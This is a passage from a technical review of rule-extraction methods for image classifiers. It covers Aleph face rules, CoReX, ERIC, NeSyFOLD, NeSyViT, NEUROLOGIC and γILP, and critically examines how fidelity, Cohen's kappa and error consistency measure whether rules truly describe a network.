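| Adience: woman or man | VGG16 | 400 training, 400 test | 1.000 and 0.998 |
| ImageNet: teapot or vase | VGG16 | 331 | 0.997 |
| PathMNIST: cancerous or healthy | ResNet-50 | 496 training, 1,896 test | 1.000 and 0.998 |

These figures are weaker evidence than those for the earlier face rules, although they look as good. Finzel and colleagues learned a separate set of rules from each sample and mention no further images for scoring it, so they appear to have measured fidelity on the images that Aleph learned from. Rabold and colleagues scored their rules almost entirely on images that Aleph had not learned from.

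Measuring fidelity on the same images the rules were learned from could make it meaningless. Aleph stores the positive examples it can't cover with a rule, and by default it rejects rules that cover negative examples. If the stored examples counted as part of the explanation, fidelity on these images would always be 100%, even for a network that classified at random.

Finzel and colleagues evidently did not count the stored examples. The fidelity for teapots corresponds to one disagreement in 331 images, and they describe a teapot that the network recognised and the rules did not. When the target class is "woman", the Adience test sample likewise has one disagreement in 400 images and one image that no rule covers. Both images would have been matches if the stored examples had been included.

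A rule that covers only two or three images is hardly better than a stored example. In the Picasso training sample, 348 filters passed the threshold, which gave Aleph 120,756 possible conditions of the form "X is above Y" to choose from. Some of these are bound to hold by chance for a few accepted faces and no rejected ones. The broadest rule covered 44 of the 257 accepted faces. It is hard to say how well such a collection of rules would do on new images.

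In the same sample, VGG16 wrongly accepted seven scrambled faces, and the rules disagreed with VGG16 on seven images. The published figures don't show whether these are the same seven images. If they are, the rules matched every true label but reproduced none of the network's mistakes.

### Switching filters off

Fidelity compares only the answers of the rules and the network, so Finzel and colleagues also changed the networks. They first set the output of all filters below the relevance threshold to zero and measured the F1 score. They then also zeroed the filters in Aleph's rules and measured the score again. If the rules contain filters that matter to the classification, the second score should be lower.

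| Sample and target class | Irrelevant filters off | F1 | Rule filters also off | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 164 | 0.992 | 44 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 162 | 0.992 | 31 | 0.669 |
| Adience, women, training | 8 | 0.991 | 10 | 0.944 |
| Adience, women, test | 5 | 0.871 | 10 | 0.808 |
| Adience, men, training | 8 | 0.991 | 9 | 0.990 |
| Adience, men, test | 5 | 0.871 | 6 | 0.867 |
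| Teapots | 14 | 1.000 | 10 | 1.000 |
| Vases | 14 | 1.000 | 13 | 1.000 |
| PathMNIST, training | 1,378 | 0.987 | 6 | 0.987 |
| PathMNIST, test | 1,367 | 0.937 | 7 | 0.937 |

On the Picasso training images, VGG16 performed almost as well without 164 of its 512 filters, but its F1 score fell to 0.299 when another 44 were removed. If F1 refers to the face class, this score on a balanced set means that the network rejected at least 65% of the normal faces. The score of 0.669 on the test images may mean the opposite, that the network accepted nearly every image, since accepting all of them would score 0.667. In either case, the network could no longer do the task.

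Finzel and colleagues do not report a run with 44 other relevant filters switched off, though there were 304 to choose from in the Picasso training sample. The filters in the most widely applicable rules were usually among the top fifth by relevance, so removing any 44 filters of that rank might do the same damage, whether or not Aleph had used them. The test therefore supports the relevance measure but does not show that the rules add anything to it. A fair control would switch off several random selections of filters, in separate runs, that have similar relevance but are not in any rule.

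Finzel and colleagues also conclude that the spatial arrangement of the concepts contributes to the network's performance. The masking test can't establish that, because switching a filter off removes all its information, including whether the concept is present.

The teapot result is the most problematic for the rules. Aleph's rules agreed with the network on 330 of 331 images and used concepts that included the spout, handle and lid. But VGG16 still classified the training images perfectly without any of the ten filters in those rules. The most likely reason is that other filters detect the same parts or other differences between teapots and vases, since 488 relevant filters were still active. Even so, the ten filters may well have contributed to the original scores.

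For PathMNIST, even the "irrelevant" filters had some effect. Switching off 1,367 of them lowered the F1 score on test images from 0.971 to 0.937. Also switching off the seven rule filters did not change the score further.

### Forty-four numbers or three names

The earlier face rule for VGG16 needs only a nose, a mouth and one further part. The rules from the Picasso training images use 44 filters, and the three that cover the most faces are:

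- Face, if concept 357 is above concept 407.
- Face, if concept 407 is right of concept 101.
- Face, if concept 492 is below concept 282.

To understand the rules, people have to look at example images for each filter and find a name for it, and a suitable name may not exist. There are also many more rules to read. By default, Aleph allows at most three conditions per rule, and each condition contains at most two filters, so covering 44 filters takes at least eight rules.

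The list is long partly because of how the program searches for rules. Finzel and colleagues repeated the experiments with Popper, a newer ILP program, under two settings for the order in which concepts and relations could enter a rule. For teapots, one setting produced rules with 3 filters and the other produced rules with 370, both with 100% fidelity. On the Picasso training images, the rules had 3 filters with 87.5% fidelity and 193 filters with 86.6%. A short rule set can often describe the same answers as a long one, so the number of filters in a rule set is weak evidence of how many the network uses.

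Some of the relations are also less informative than they look. In the Adience test sample, one rule classifies a face as male if concept 259 is above concept 417, and another does so if concept 259 is below concept 417. Unless the filters have different relevance signs in the two rules, the rules together only require both concepts to be present. The largest group of faces that the rules classify as female has eyes above a smiling mouth. Eyes are above the mouth in any upright face, so the informative part must be the smile. One of the main rules for cancerous tissue has no spatial relation and requires only that concept 110 be present.

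A smile as a sign of a woman is still worth knowing about, because it suggests that the network learned a bias in the photographs. Finzel and colleagues found other oddities by grouping images according to which rules covered them:

- The teapot that no rule covered has a spout, but the spout filter was not relevant enough in that image to pass the threshold. There was therefore no fact about it, and the rule with the best coverage failed. The network had made no mistake.
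- A man whom the network classified as a woman matched none of the rules for women. Finzel and colleagues take this to mean that the network used none of its most relevant concepts for him. It is also possible that it used them in a combination for which Aleph had no general rule.
- A small group of faces depended on a filter that responded to an artefact at the edge of the image. When Finzel and colleagues barred this filter from the rules, Aleph found replacements that covered every earlier image except one outlier.

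The last case is useful for finding bad data, but changing the rules did not change the network. It may still respond to the edge of the image, even though the new rules no longer include it.

Finzel and colleagues also asked four people experienced in birdwatching or bird photography to rank explanations of how a network distinguished similar species. The raters ranked official species descriptions and heatmaps combined with verbal rules above heatmaps or rules alone. They agreed fairly well about sparrows (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all about blackbirds (0.18). They judged how useful the explanations were and did not have to predict the network's answers.

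### Looking up relations in a knowledge graph

CoReX measures relations between regions of an image. Ferreira dos Santos's doctoral thesis at Dublin City University, *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules* (2025), instead takes relations from a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "a wheel is part of a bicycle". The thesis uses ResNet-152, a network trained on ImageNet. Ferreira dos Santos used Network Dissection to label its filters with 162 concepts and replaced its final layer with a linear classifier for two new datasets. Action40 has 9,532 photographs of 40 activities, such as riding a bike, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 very small images in ten classes.

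For each image, Ferreira dos Santos took the ten most active filters and searched the graph for direct links between their concepts. To get the global candidates, Ferreira dos Santos repeated the search with the ten most important concepts for each class. On Action40, the searches produced 2,495 different candidates for single images and 339 for classes.

A link in the graph shows only that people consider two things related, so the candidates had to be tested on the network. Ferreira dos Santos used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had marked pairs of objects and described how they are related. The network received the marked region of a photograph, and if the filters for both concepts were among the ten most active, this counted as a match. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo write in *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* that they required more than one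 match before counting a relation as learned, to make the result more reliable. About 8% of the global and 9% of the local candidates passed on Action40, compared with 2% and 3% on CIFAR-10.

In a photograph of someone fixing a car, for example, two of thirty candidates remained, "person has a hand" and "wheel is part of a bicycle". But the test would give the same result for a network that detected wheels and bicycles separately and had no information about how they fit together. The test shows that two concepts occur together, but the relation still comes from the graph. The concepts can be doubtful too. In a photograph of a smoker, the labels of the ten most active filters included "bathtub", "airplane" and "dog".

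### From phrases to rules

For the rules, Ferreira dos Santos replaced Network Dissection and the knowledge graph with GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 listed typical features and surroundings of each class, which gave 175 phrases for CIFAR-10 and 661 for Action40. CLIP-Dissect then matched the phrases to filters by comparing the filters' activations with how well each phrase fitted each image. The phrases matched to the ten filters most active on an image became the facts about that image.

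A phrase such as "a person with a cigarette in their hand" contains a relation, but the rules treat the whole phrase as a single yes-or-no fact. The rules are therefore propositional and can't apply "in their hand" to any other object. One rule, for example, classifies an image as "riding a bike" if it has the phrases "body strength" and "gloves".

The program that learned the rules was FastLAS, which can leave examples uncovered at a price. It looks for the set of rules *H* with the lowest value of

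$$|H| + \sum_{e \ \text{not covered}} p_e$$

where |*H*| is the total length of the rules and *p_e* is the penalty for failing on example *e*. The penalty is higher when the match between phrases and filters is more certain, so FastLAS can ignore a doubtful image instead of adding a rule for it.

The examples had their true classes as labels, not the network's answers. The published scores are therefore accuracies and say nothing direct about fidelity. They are also low:

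| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Action40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.161 | 0.037 |
| 4,000 | 0.206 | 0.093 |

Choosing one class at random would give 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.025 on Action40. The rules could return several classes or none, and Ferreira dos Santos counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the first five. The results look even worse given this lenient scoring.

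Ferreira dos Santos attributes the failure mainly to the phrases. "Shaped object" appeared in almost every Action40 class, so it could not tell them apart. Images of people watching television had phrases such as "fresh vegetables" and "clean dishes". The class "riding a bike" alone needed 65 rules, which included sensible phrases such as "a tire" and "a sidewalk" but did not work well on new images.

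The network's filters did contain enough information to do much better. With 4,000 training images, a linear classifier built on the earlier concept method reached 0.675 on CIFAR-10 and 0.718 on Action40. Reducing each image to a list of ten phrases evidently lost much of that information, since the list leaves out the strength of the activations and the positions of the things the phrases describe.

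## What other methods extract rules from image classifiers?

Researchers began extracting rules from neural networks around 1990, when a typical network had a few dozen neurons and its inputs were measurements such as the length of a petal. People can understand a rule about petal length, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a rule about single pixels is useless to a reader. Most newer methods therefore extract rules about the network's filters, but they usually discard where in the image a filter detected something.

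### Why the early methods failed on images

In *ERIC* (2020), Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi describe a distinction from the 1990s between pedagogical and decompositional methods. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, while decompositional methods write rules for individual neurons and then combine them. The face rules mix the two approaches, since their labels come from the network's outputs and their facts from its activations.

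KBANN, by Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and colleagues, turned rules written by experts into a small network and corrected them by training the network on examples. To extract the corrected rules, Towell and Shavlik wrote them in the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". Without this form, "at least 10 of these 20" would take 184,756 separate rules. According to Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, the form also reduced the complexity of the search from exponential to roughly cubic. But KBANN needs experts to state rough rules about the inputs, which nobody can do for pixels.

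TREPAN, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, is a pedagogical method. It generates inputs, uses the network to classify them, and grows a decision tree from the resulting labels. It works on networks of any depth, but its tree still tests input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and moving a face slightly to one side changes the results of many tests on single pixels.

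DeepRED, which Jan Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, describes each neuron by rules about the previous layer, then substitutes these rules into one another until only inputs are left. The number of rules can grow very quickly. If each neuron is described by two alternative rules with three conditions each, replacing the conditions once gives 2 × 2³ = 16 rules of nine conditions, and replacing them again gives 16 × 2⁹ = 8,192 rules of 27 conditions, before any simplification. Zilke and colleagues had tested networks with as few as 15 hidden neurons. When Geng and colleagues tried DeepRED on a network for handwritten digits with four layers of 256 neurons, it aborted every time.

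### ERIC: every filter is on or off

Townsend and colleagues avoided the explosion by stopping at the convolutional layers. Their method, ERIC, assumes that each filter detects one concept.

ERIC first reduces every filter to on or off. It adds up the absolute values in the filter's activation map, written ‖*A_k(x)*‖₁ for filter *k* and image *x*, and compares the sum with the filter's average over the *n* training images:

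$$\text{filter } k \text{ is on if}\quad \lVert A_k(x)\rVert_1 > \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A_k(x_i)\rVert_1$$

ERIC counts a filter as on for a photograph if the sum of its map is above the filter's average, for example 140 against an average of 90. It then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these on-off values, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. A person names each filter in the rules after looking at the ten training images that activate it most.

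Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on VGG16 networks that they had trained on photographs of roads. Each network learned three of five classes (desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street). Rules about the last convolutional layer were 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points less accurate on test images than the network, and about 10 points less accurate on average. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, 25 rules about 33 filters reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the network. ERIC can also describe one layer's filters in terms of the previous layer's, but the set of rules then grows exponentially with each added layer and becomes less accurate.

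One of the 25 rules classifies a scene as a street if there is a crowd and no grass. This is enough to tell streets from forests and deserts, the only alternatives, but it would be a poor general definition of a street. Another rule classifies a scene as a desert road if there is grass and no trees. When VGG16 mistook a forest road with few visible trees for a desert road, this rule made the same mistake. Some of the filter names are less convincing. Townsend and colleagues called one filter "TreesMisc" because its images had little in common except something in the middle, such as cars, a lake or planks of wood.

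Adding up a filter's activation map discards all positions. A nose filter gives about the same sum whether the nose is in the centre of a face or in the place of an eye. On Picasso images, ERIC could therefore separate the classes only if some filter responded to the arrangement itself. That is possible, because a filter in VGG16's last convolutional layer receives information from an area of 196 by 196 pixels, which can hold most of a face. But the rule would then be "face, if filter 300 is on", and the spatial relation would appear only in the filter's name, provided the person naming it noticed the relation.

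### NeSyFOLD: rules with exceptions

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) kept the on-off filters and replaced the decision tree with FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions, such as "a bird flies unless it is a penguin". FOLD-SE-M first looks for conditions that cover many positive examples. If those conditions also cover too many negative examples, it swaps the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions. The finished rules have a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the class.

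NeSyFOLD also names the filters automatically. It takes the ten images that activate a filter most, keeps only the regions where the filter is active, and compares them with masks that label every object. If the regions mostly show cabinets and doors, it names the filter "cabinets1 door1". This step requires images with such masks, which Padalkar and colleagues took from a public collection of scenes.

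The table compares NeSyFOLD with ERIC on room photographs and German traffic signs. Size is the total number of conditions in all rules.

| Task | Network's accuracy | ERIC: fidelity, size | NeSyFOLD: fidelity, size | NeSyFOLD after retraining: fidelity, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.97 | 0.89, 52 | 0.93, 28 | 0.93, 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 0.94 | 0.82, 118 | 0.85, 49 | 0.87, 16 |
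| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.65, 171 | 0.67, 131 | 0.70, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.39, 208 | 0.46, 131 | 0.49, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.73, 626 | 0.75, 418 | 0.85, 99 |

Padalkar and colleagues give average fidelities of 0.70 for ERIC and 0.78 for NeSyFOLD, but NeSyFOLD's average also includes two sets of road scenes for which ERIC has no fidelity figure. On the five tasks in the table, the averages are 0.70 and 0.73, so NeSyFOLD's main advantage is its shorter rules.

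Retraining the network with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on a few strongly active filters, shortens the rules much further. These shorter rules describe the retrained network, so they don't help someone who wants to understand the original one. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a variant of NeSyFOLD that first groups filters with similar activation maps.

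With ten kinds of room, the rules contradict the network on more than half of the images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the information lost when more filters are reduced to on or off. They also propose classifying images with the rules instead of the layers after the last convolutional one. This lowers accuracy from 0.97 to 0.92 for two kinds of room and from 0.70 to 0.42 for ten.

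### NeSyViT: new concepts for a vision transformer

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no filters of this kind in their last layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector. In every layer, each vector takes in information from all the others. An additional vector collects information about the whole image, and the final layer uses this vector to choose the class.

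NeSyViT, which Padalkar and Gupta (2025) present in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, removes this final layer. In its place is a layer of 128 units with outputs between 0 and 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\alpha L_{\text{contrast}} + \beta L_{\text{entropy}} + \gamma L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The contrast term is small if images of the same class have similar outputs and images of different classes have different ones. The entropy term penalises outputs between 0 and 1. The entropy of an output *z* is −*z* log *z* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *z*), which is 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.06 at 0.99. The sparsity term keeps most units near 0. After training, NeSyViT rounds the outputs to 0 or 1, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from them.

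On the ten kinds of room, NeSyViT reached 94% accuracy with ten rules and 14 conditions, compared with 76% for an ordinary vision transformer. On traffic signs, it reached 98% with 43 rules and 51 conditions, compared with the ordinary transformer's 99%. The rules are short and accurate, but they don't explain the ordinary transformer. Padalkar and Gupta trained the modified model for 50 epochs and mention no frozen layers, so the weights inside the transformer probably changed too. Even if those weights stayed the same, the modified model lacks the layer that made the original decision, and Padalkar and Gupta don't report fidelity.

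The rules may contribute little to the improvement in accuracy. The ordinary transformer was trained without the contrast term, and a fair comparison would put an ordinary classification layer on top of the same 128 units.

The 43 rules for 43 classes contain only 51 conditions in total, so most rules must have a single condition. They may also be this short because a unit can satisfy both the contrast and sparsity terms by switching on for exactly one class. A rule such as "bedroom, if unit 106 is on" would then mostly repeat the network's answer.

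For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, unit 106 did respond to beds. The next rule gives "bathroom" if there is no bed and no water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range. The last rule gives "kitchen" if there is a refrigerator. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that the two units behind these kitchen objects respond to mixtures of things and that the names automatically assigned to them can be misleading.

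### NEUROLOGIC: rules for a thousand classes

Geng and colleagues used their method, NEUROLOGIC, to extract rules from a much larger classifier, ResNet50, without changing it. ResNet50 distinguishes the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each class, NEUROLOGIC selects the 15 neurons before the output layer that contribute most to the class score, measured by the average of activation times weight. It then sets each neuron's threshold to the value that best separates the class from the others.

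Every image now has a pattern of 15 yes-or-no values for each class. NEUROLOGIC collects the patterns that occur in a class's training images and joins them with "or". There are 236 patterns per class on average, or about 236,000 for the whole network. These rules classified 71.27% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for ResNet50. Geng and colleagues do not report how often the rules and ResNet50 gave the same answer.

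To name the neurons, NEUROLOGIC hides parts of an image and records which parts, when hidden, switch a neuron off. People then look at these parts and name what they see. One resulting rule is that an image shows an English Springer, a dog breed, if it contains a nose, ears and legs. This rule covered all 892 images of English Springers that Geng and colleagues checked, and a similar rule about tyres, truck body and truck head covered 779 of 904 images of garbage trucks.

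A rule that any beagle satisfies can easily cover all the English Springers. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and Geng and colleagues don't report how many images of other breeds the rule also covers. The neurons may respond to something more specific that the word "nose" doesn't capture, perhaps the breed's colouring around the nose.

The only variable in the rules of Geng and colleagues is the image, so the rules can't relate the nose to the ears. Geng and colleagues call them first-order, but in the terms used for the face rules they are propositional. ResNet50 also averages each activation map over all positions before its output layer, so the neurons that NEUROLOGIC uses don't encode where a part was.

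### Concepts from people and ontologies

Other researchers start from concepts that people have already defined. João Ferreira, Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro, Ricardo Gonçalves and João Leite did this in 2022 with small additional networks called mapping networks. According to Padalkar and colleagues, these networks translate the main network's activations into the concepts, and a logical theory learned from data connects the concepts.

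Mapping networks are similar to the detectors for eyes, noses and mouths, except that those detectors are linear. A mapping network can find concepts that a linear detector would miss, but its success is weaker evidence about what the main network represents.

Concept induction uses an ontology, a formal list of classes and the relations between them. The method takes images that strongly activate a neuron as positive examples and images that barely activate it as negative ones, then looks for a logical description that fits only the positive group. The description is in description logic, which has no variables but can express relations. The face rule for VGG16 would look like this:

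$$\text{Image} \sqcap \exists\,\text{contains}.(\text{Nose} \sqcap \exists\,\text{above}.\text{Mouth} \sqcap \exists\,\text{below}.\text{Part})$$

It describes an image that contains a nose which is above a mouth and below some other part.

Applications of concept induction to neurons have not used this ability. Earlier work related neurons to the objects in an image. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) used 338 measurements of texture, colour, edges and similar properties to study what networks respond to in the background of farm photographs. In a previous study, networks had distinguished crops from weeds with 85.6–92.4% accuracy from 20-by-20-pixel patches, most of which showed little or nothing of the plant. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%.

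Dalal and colleagues studied four kinds of convolutional network on five datasets. They learned descriptions from 70% of the images and used the rest to test them statistically. Of 48,013 neuron-feature pairs, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones, which makes sense because deeper filters tend to respond to things that texture measurements describe poorly.

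The rate did not rise with the networks' dependence on background. It was highest for sugarcane, where dependence was moderate, and lowest for cassava, where dependence was high. Concept induction of this kind describes neurons instead of the classifier's decisions, so it produces no surrogate whose fidelity could be measured.

### Networks that compute with rules

All the methods so far, except NeSyViT, produce rules that describe a network but that the network doesn't use to classify images. Another approach is to build a network whose calculations are logical operations, so that its weights already contain the rules.

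Semi-symbolic layers, which Nuri Cingillioglu and Alessandra Russo introduced in 2021, do this with a special bias. For inputs *x_i* between −1 (false) and 1 (true), a unit computes

$$\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \delta\big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big)$$

The unit acts as "and" when *δ* = 1 and as "or" when *δ* = −1. If two inputs both have a weight of 3, the bias for "and" is 3 − 6 = −3. Two true inputs give 6 − 3 = 3, which tanh maps to almost 1. One true and one false input give −3, which tanh maps to almost −1. The rule omits inputs with weights near zero and negates inputs with negative weights.

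*Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes a network that learns logical formulas about a three-by-three board. A small convolutional network reads each cell and has three output units, which the researchers identify after training as X, O or blank. The formulas combine facts about single cells, such as "there is an X in the centre", so they can describe an arrangement only cell by cell. Three Xs in the top row need a different formula from three Xs in the middle row. This would be enough for Picasso faces, whose parts have only four possible places, but not for faces that can be anywhere in a photograph.

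Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, go further with γILP, a network that learns rules with variables for objects. Each of its layers multiplies the inputs by weights that add up to 1, subtracts a fixed number *d*, replaces negative results with 0, and divides by 1 − *d*. For two inputs *a* and *b* with weights of ½ and *d* = ½, this comes to

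$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)$$

which is how Łukasiewicz logic defines "and". In this logic, truth ranges from 0 to 1, so if *a* is 0.9 true and *b* is 0.8 true, "*a* and *b*" is 0.7 true. "Or" is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. The usual units of a neural network can compute both exactly, and a network made only of such operations can be translated into a formula without any approximation.

γILP does need one, because its weights never reach zero. To obtain a readable rule, Gao and colleagues keep only the conditions whose weights exceed a threshold. If the data include relations between objects, γILP can use them in its rules. If not, it puts a placeholder between two groups of objects, and a language model later proposes a meaning for the placeholder from example images. A wrong guess at this stage would give a misleading rule, even though the network's own calculation was logical.

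### Readable models or surrogates?

Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a surrogate that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary, while one that sometimes disagrees gives a false account of some decisions, and people can't tell which ones. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

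The first part of this argument applies fully to ERIC and NeSyFOLD, whose rules often contradict the network. It applies less well to the face rules, even though they agree with the networks on more than 99% of the test images. Those rules can't replace the network because they depend on detectors that read its activations. Someone could build a separate face-part detector and apply the rules to its output, which is roughly what Rudin would recommend, but the resulting new classifier wouldn't explain the original network.

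Townsend and colleagues accept that designers may prefer readable models where people have to justify decisions, as doctors do. But they object that such models search a more restricted space during training and so may miss patterns nobody knew about. ERIC lets people discover such patterns in an ordinary network after training.

Rudin's recommendation also has a limit for images, because it makes the last part of the decision readable but leaves the recognition of the parts as opaque as before. Rudin helped develop a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, so the label "bird" can be justified by a wing and a beak. The final step is easy to follow, but what counts as a wing still depends on a convolutional network. Similarly, people can check every logical step in NeSyViT and still not know what unit 43 detects.

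### Which methods can state an arrangement?

The table covers the methods with enough available detail to compare. A dash in the last column means that there is no separate network for the rules to agree with, or that the method describes single neurons.

| Method | Source of concepts | Type of rule | Spatial relations | Changes the network? | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face rules with Aleph | Parts labelled by people | First-order | Yes | No | 0.991–0.998 |
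| CoReX | Relevant filters | First-order | Yes | No | 0.986–1.000 |
| ERIC | Filters | Propositional | No | No | 0.39–0.89 |
| NeSyFOLD | Filters | Propositional | No | Only with Elite BackProp | 0.46–0.94 |
| NeSyViT | 128 new units | Propositional | No | Yes | None |
| NEUROLOGIC | Neurons before the output | Propositional | No | No | None for ResNet50 |
| Concept induction | Objects or image measurements | Description logic | Possible but unused | No | – |
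| *Logic of Hypotheses* | Contents of grid cells | Propositional | Only as fixed positions | Built from rules | – |
| γILP | Groups of similar objects | First-order | If the data include them | Built from rules | – |

Five of these methods can explain the decisions of an existing classifier without having to change it: the face rules, CoReX, ERIC, NeSyFOLD and NEUROLOGIC. Of the five, only the face rules and CoReX, which both use Aleph, can express how parts are positioned relative to each other. The other three can express only which concepts are present or absent. LIME-Aleph can also express relative positions, but only for single decisions.

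The fidelity figures don't show which of these methods is best. The face rules and most of the CoReX tests involve two classes, while ERIC and NeSyFOLD were tested on up to 43. Classifying road scenes and rooms also requires much less spatial information than classifying Picasso faces. A bathtub is good evidence of a bathroom wherever it is in the picture, so a method can discard all information about position and still do well.

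Adding positions to ERIC or NeSyFOLD would be difficult because their learning programs take as input a table with one yes-or-no column per fact. With the 512 filters in VGG16's last convolutional layer, the relation "above" alone would need 512 × 511 = 261,632 columns.

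## What does close agreement between a rule and a network show?

The face rules agreed with their networks on more than 99% of the test images. Because the networks were rarely wrong, a rule that described only the true labels would have agreed with them about as often. The high agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the rules describe the networks.

### A rule written without seeing the network

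The network classifies each test image *e* as *f(e)*, the rule classifies it as *g(e)*, and its true label is *y(e)*. Fidelity, *F*, is the share of test images on which *f(e)* and *g(e)* match. The accuracies of the network, *A_f*, and the rule, *A_g*, are the shares on which each matches *y(e)*.

With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so the rule and the network agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They disagree only on images where exactly one of them is wrong. There can't be more such images than the network's errors and the rule's errors added together, which gives

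$$F \ \ge\ 1-(1-A_f)-(1-A_g) \ =\ A_f + A_g - 1$$

If the network is right on 90 of 100 images and the rule on 95, they disagree on at most 10 + 5 = 15, so fidelity is at least 85%. It is 85% if their errors fall on different images, and reaches its maximum of 95% if the network also makes all five of the rule's errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived both limits to compare image classifiers with people. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to find the minimum share of questions that a language model and its compressed copy both answer correctly.

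Suppose someone reads how Rabold and colleagues made the Picasso images and, without running a network, writes the rule that in a normal face the nose is in the centre and the mouth at the bottom. If the rule is given the true positions of the parts, it classifies every image correctly, so *A_g* is 1 and its fidelity equals the network's accuracy, which is above 99% for all three networks.

For AlexNet, the label rule would do at least as well as the rule that Aleph learned. AlexNet made at most 19 errors on the 1,998 test images, so the label rule would disagree with it at most 19 times. The learned rule disagreed with it 19 times. The comparison is slightly unfair to the learned rule, which had to rely on the detectors' positions, but the learned rule's fidelity gives no reason to think that it describes AlexNet rather than the labels.

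### When one class is rare

Half of the Picasso test images are normal faces, so a rule that rejected everything would have a fidelity of about 50%. In a task where one class is rare, an equally useless rule can look excellent. In each row of this invented example, the rule and the network agree on 950 of 1,000 images:

| Network accepts | Rule accepts | Both accept | Fidelity | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
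|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 40 | 95% | 87.8% | 0.59 |
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected if the two answers were unrelated but their shares of "yes" and "no" stayed the same. In the second row, the chance that both accept an image is 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 and the chance that both reject it is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, so *p_e* is 0.878. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) lists the usual labels, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but calls them somewhat arbitrary.

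Kappa also has a weakness, mentioned in *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024), which is that it depends on how common the classes are. The rule in the second row accepts 80% of the images that the network accepts and 4.2% of those that it rejects. On a balanced set, the same two rates would lower fidelity to 88% and raise kappa to 0.76. Reporting fidelity separately for each class, an option that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes for unbalanced data, avoids this dependence. The rule in the first row would then score 100% on rejected images and 0% on accepted ones, which would make it clear that the rule is a poor explanation.

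For the faces, using kappa instead of fidelity makes little difference. The VGG16 rule's fidelity of 99.60% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.99. Kappa subtracts only the agreement expected if the rule and the network answered independently. The label rule would have a similarly high kappa, because it and the network both follow the labels.

### What the network's errors reveal

On images that the network classifies correctly, a good description of the network and a good description of the labels give the same answer. They can differ only where the network is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore apply kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong instead of to the answers themselves, and call the result error consistency. These two invented cases both fit the published figures for VGG16:

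| VGG16's errors | Rule's errors | Shared errors | Fidelity | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 99.60% | 0 |
| 19 | 11 | 11 | 99.60% | 0.73 |

In the first case the rule describes the labels perfectly but predicts none of VGG16's mistakes, while in the second it predicts more than half of them. Rabold and colleagues report only that accuracy exceeded 99%, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

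Error consistency is hard to use on networks this accurate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when neither classifier makes an error, and that it can't be high when their accuracies are very different. When there are only a few errors, a single image can also change it a lot.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) is a rare study that directly compares descriptions of labels with descriptions of a network. Lal and Mithal trained small networks on four tables of data, including one that lists features of cars and whether buyers would find each car acceptable. They then trained one decision tree on the true labels, with no information about the network, and another, a simple version of TREPAN, on the network's answers.

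| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Fidelity of label tree | Fidelity of TREPAN | Label tree, network's errors only | TREPAN, network's errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 0.647 | 0.820 | 0.936 | 0.798 | 0.904 |
| Adult Income | 0.854 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.834 | 0.855 |
| Cars | 0.962 | 0.931 | 0.951 | 0.462 | 0.385 |
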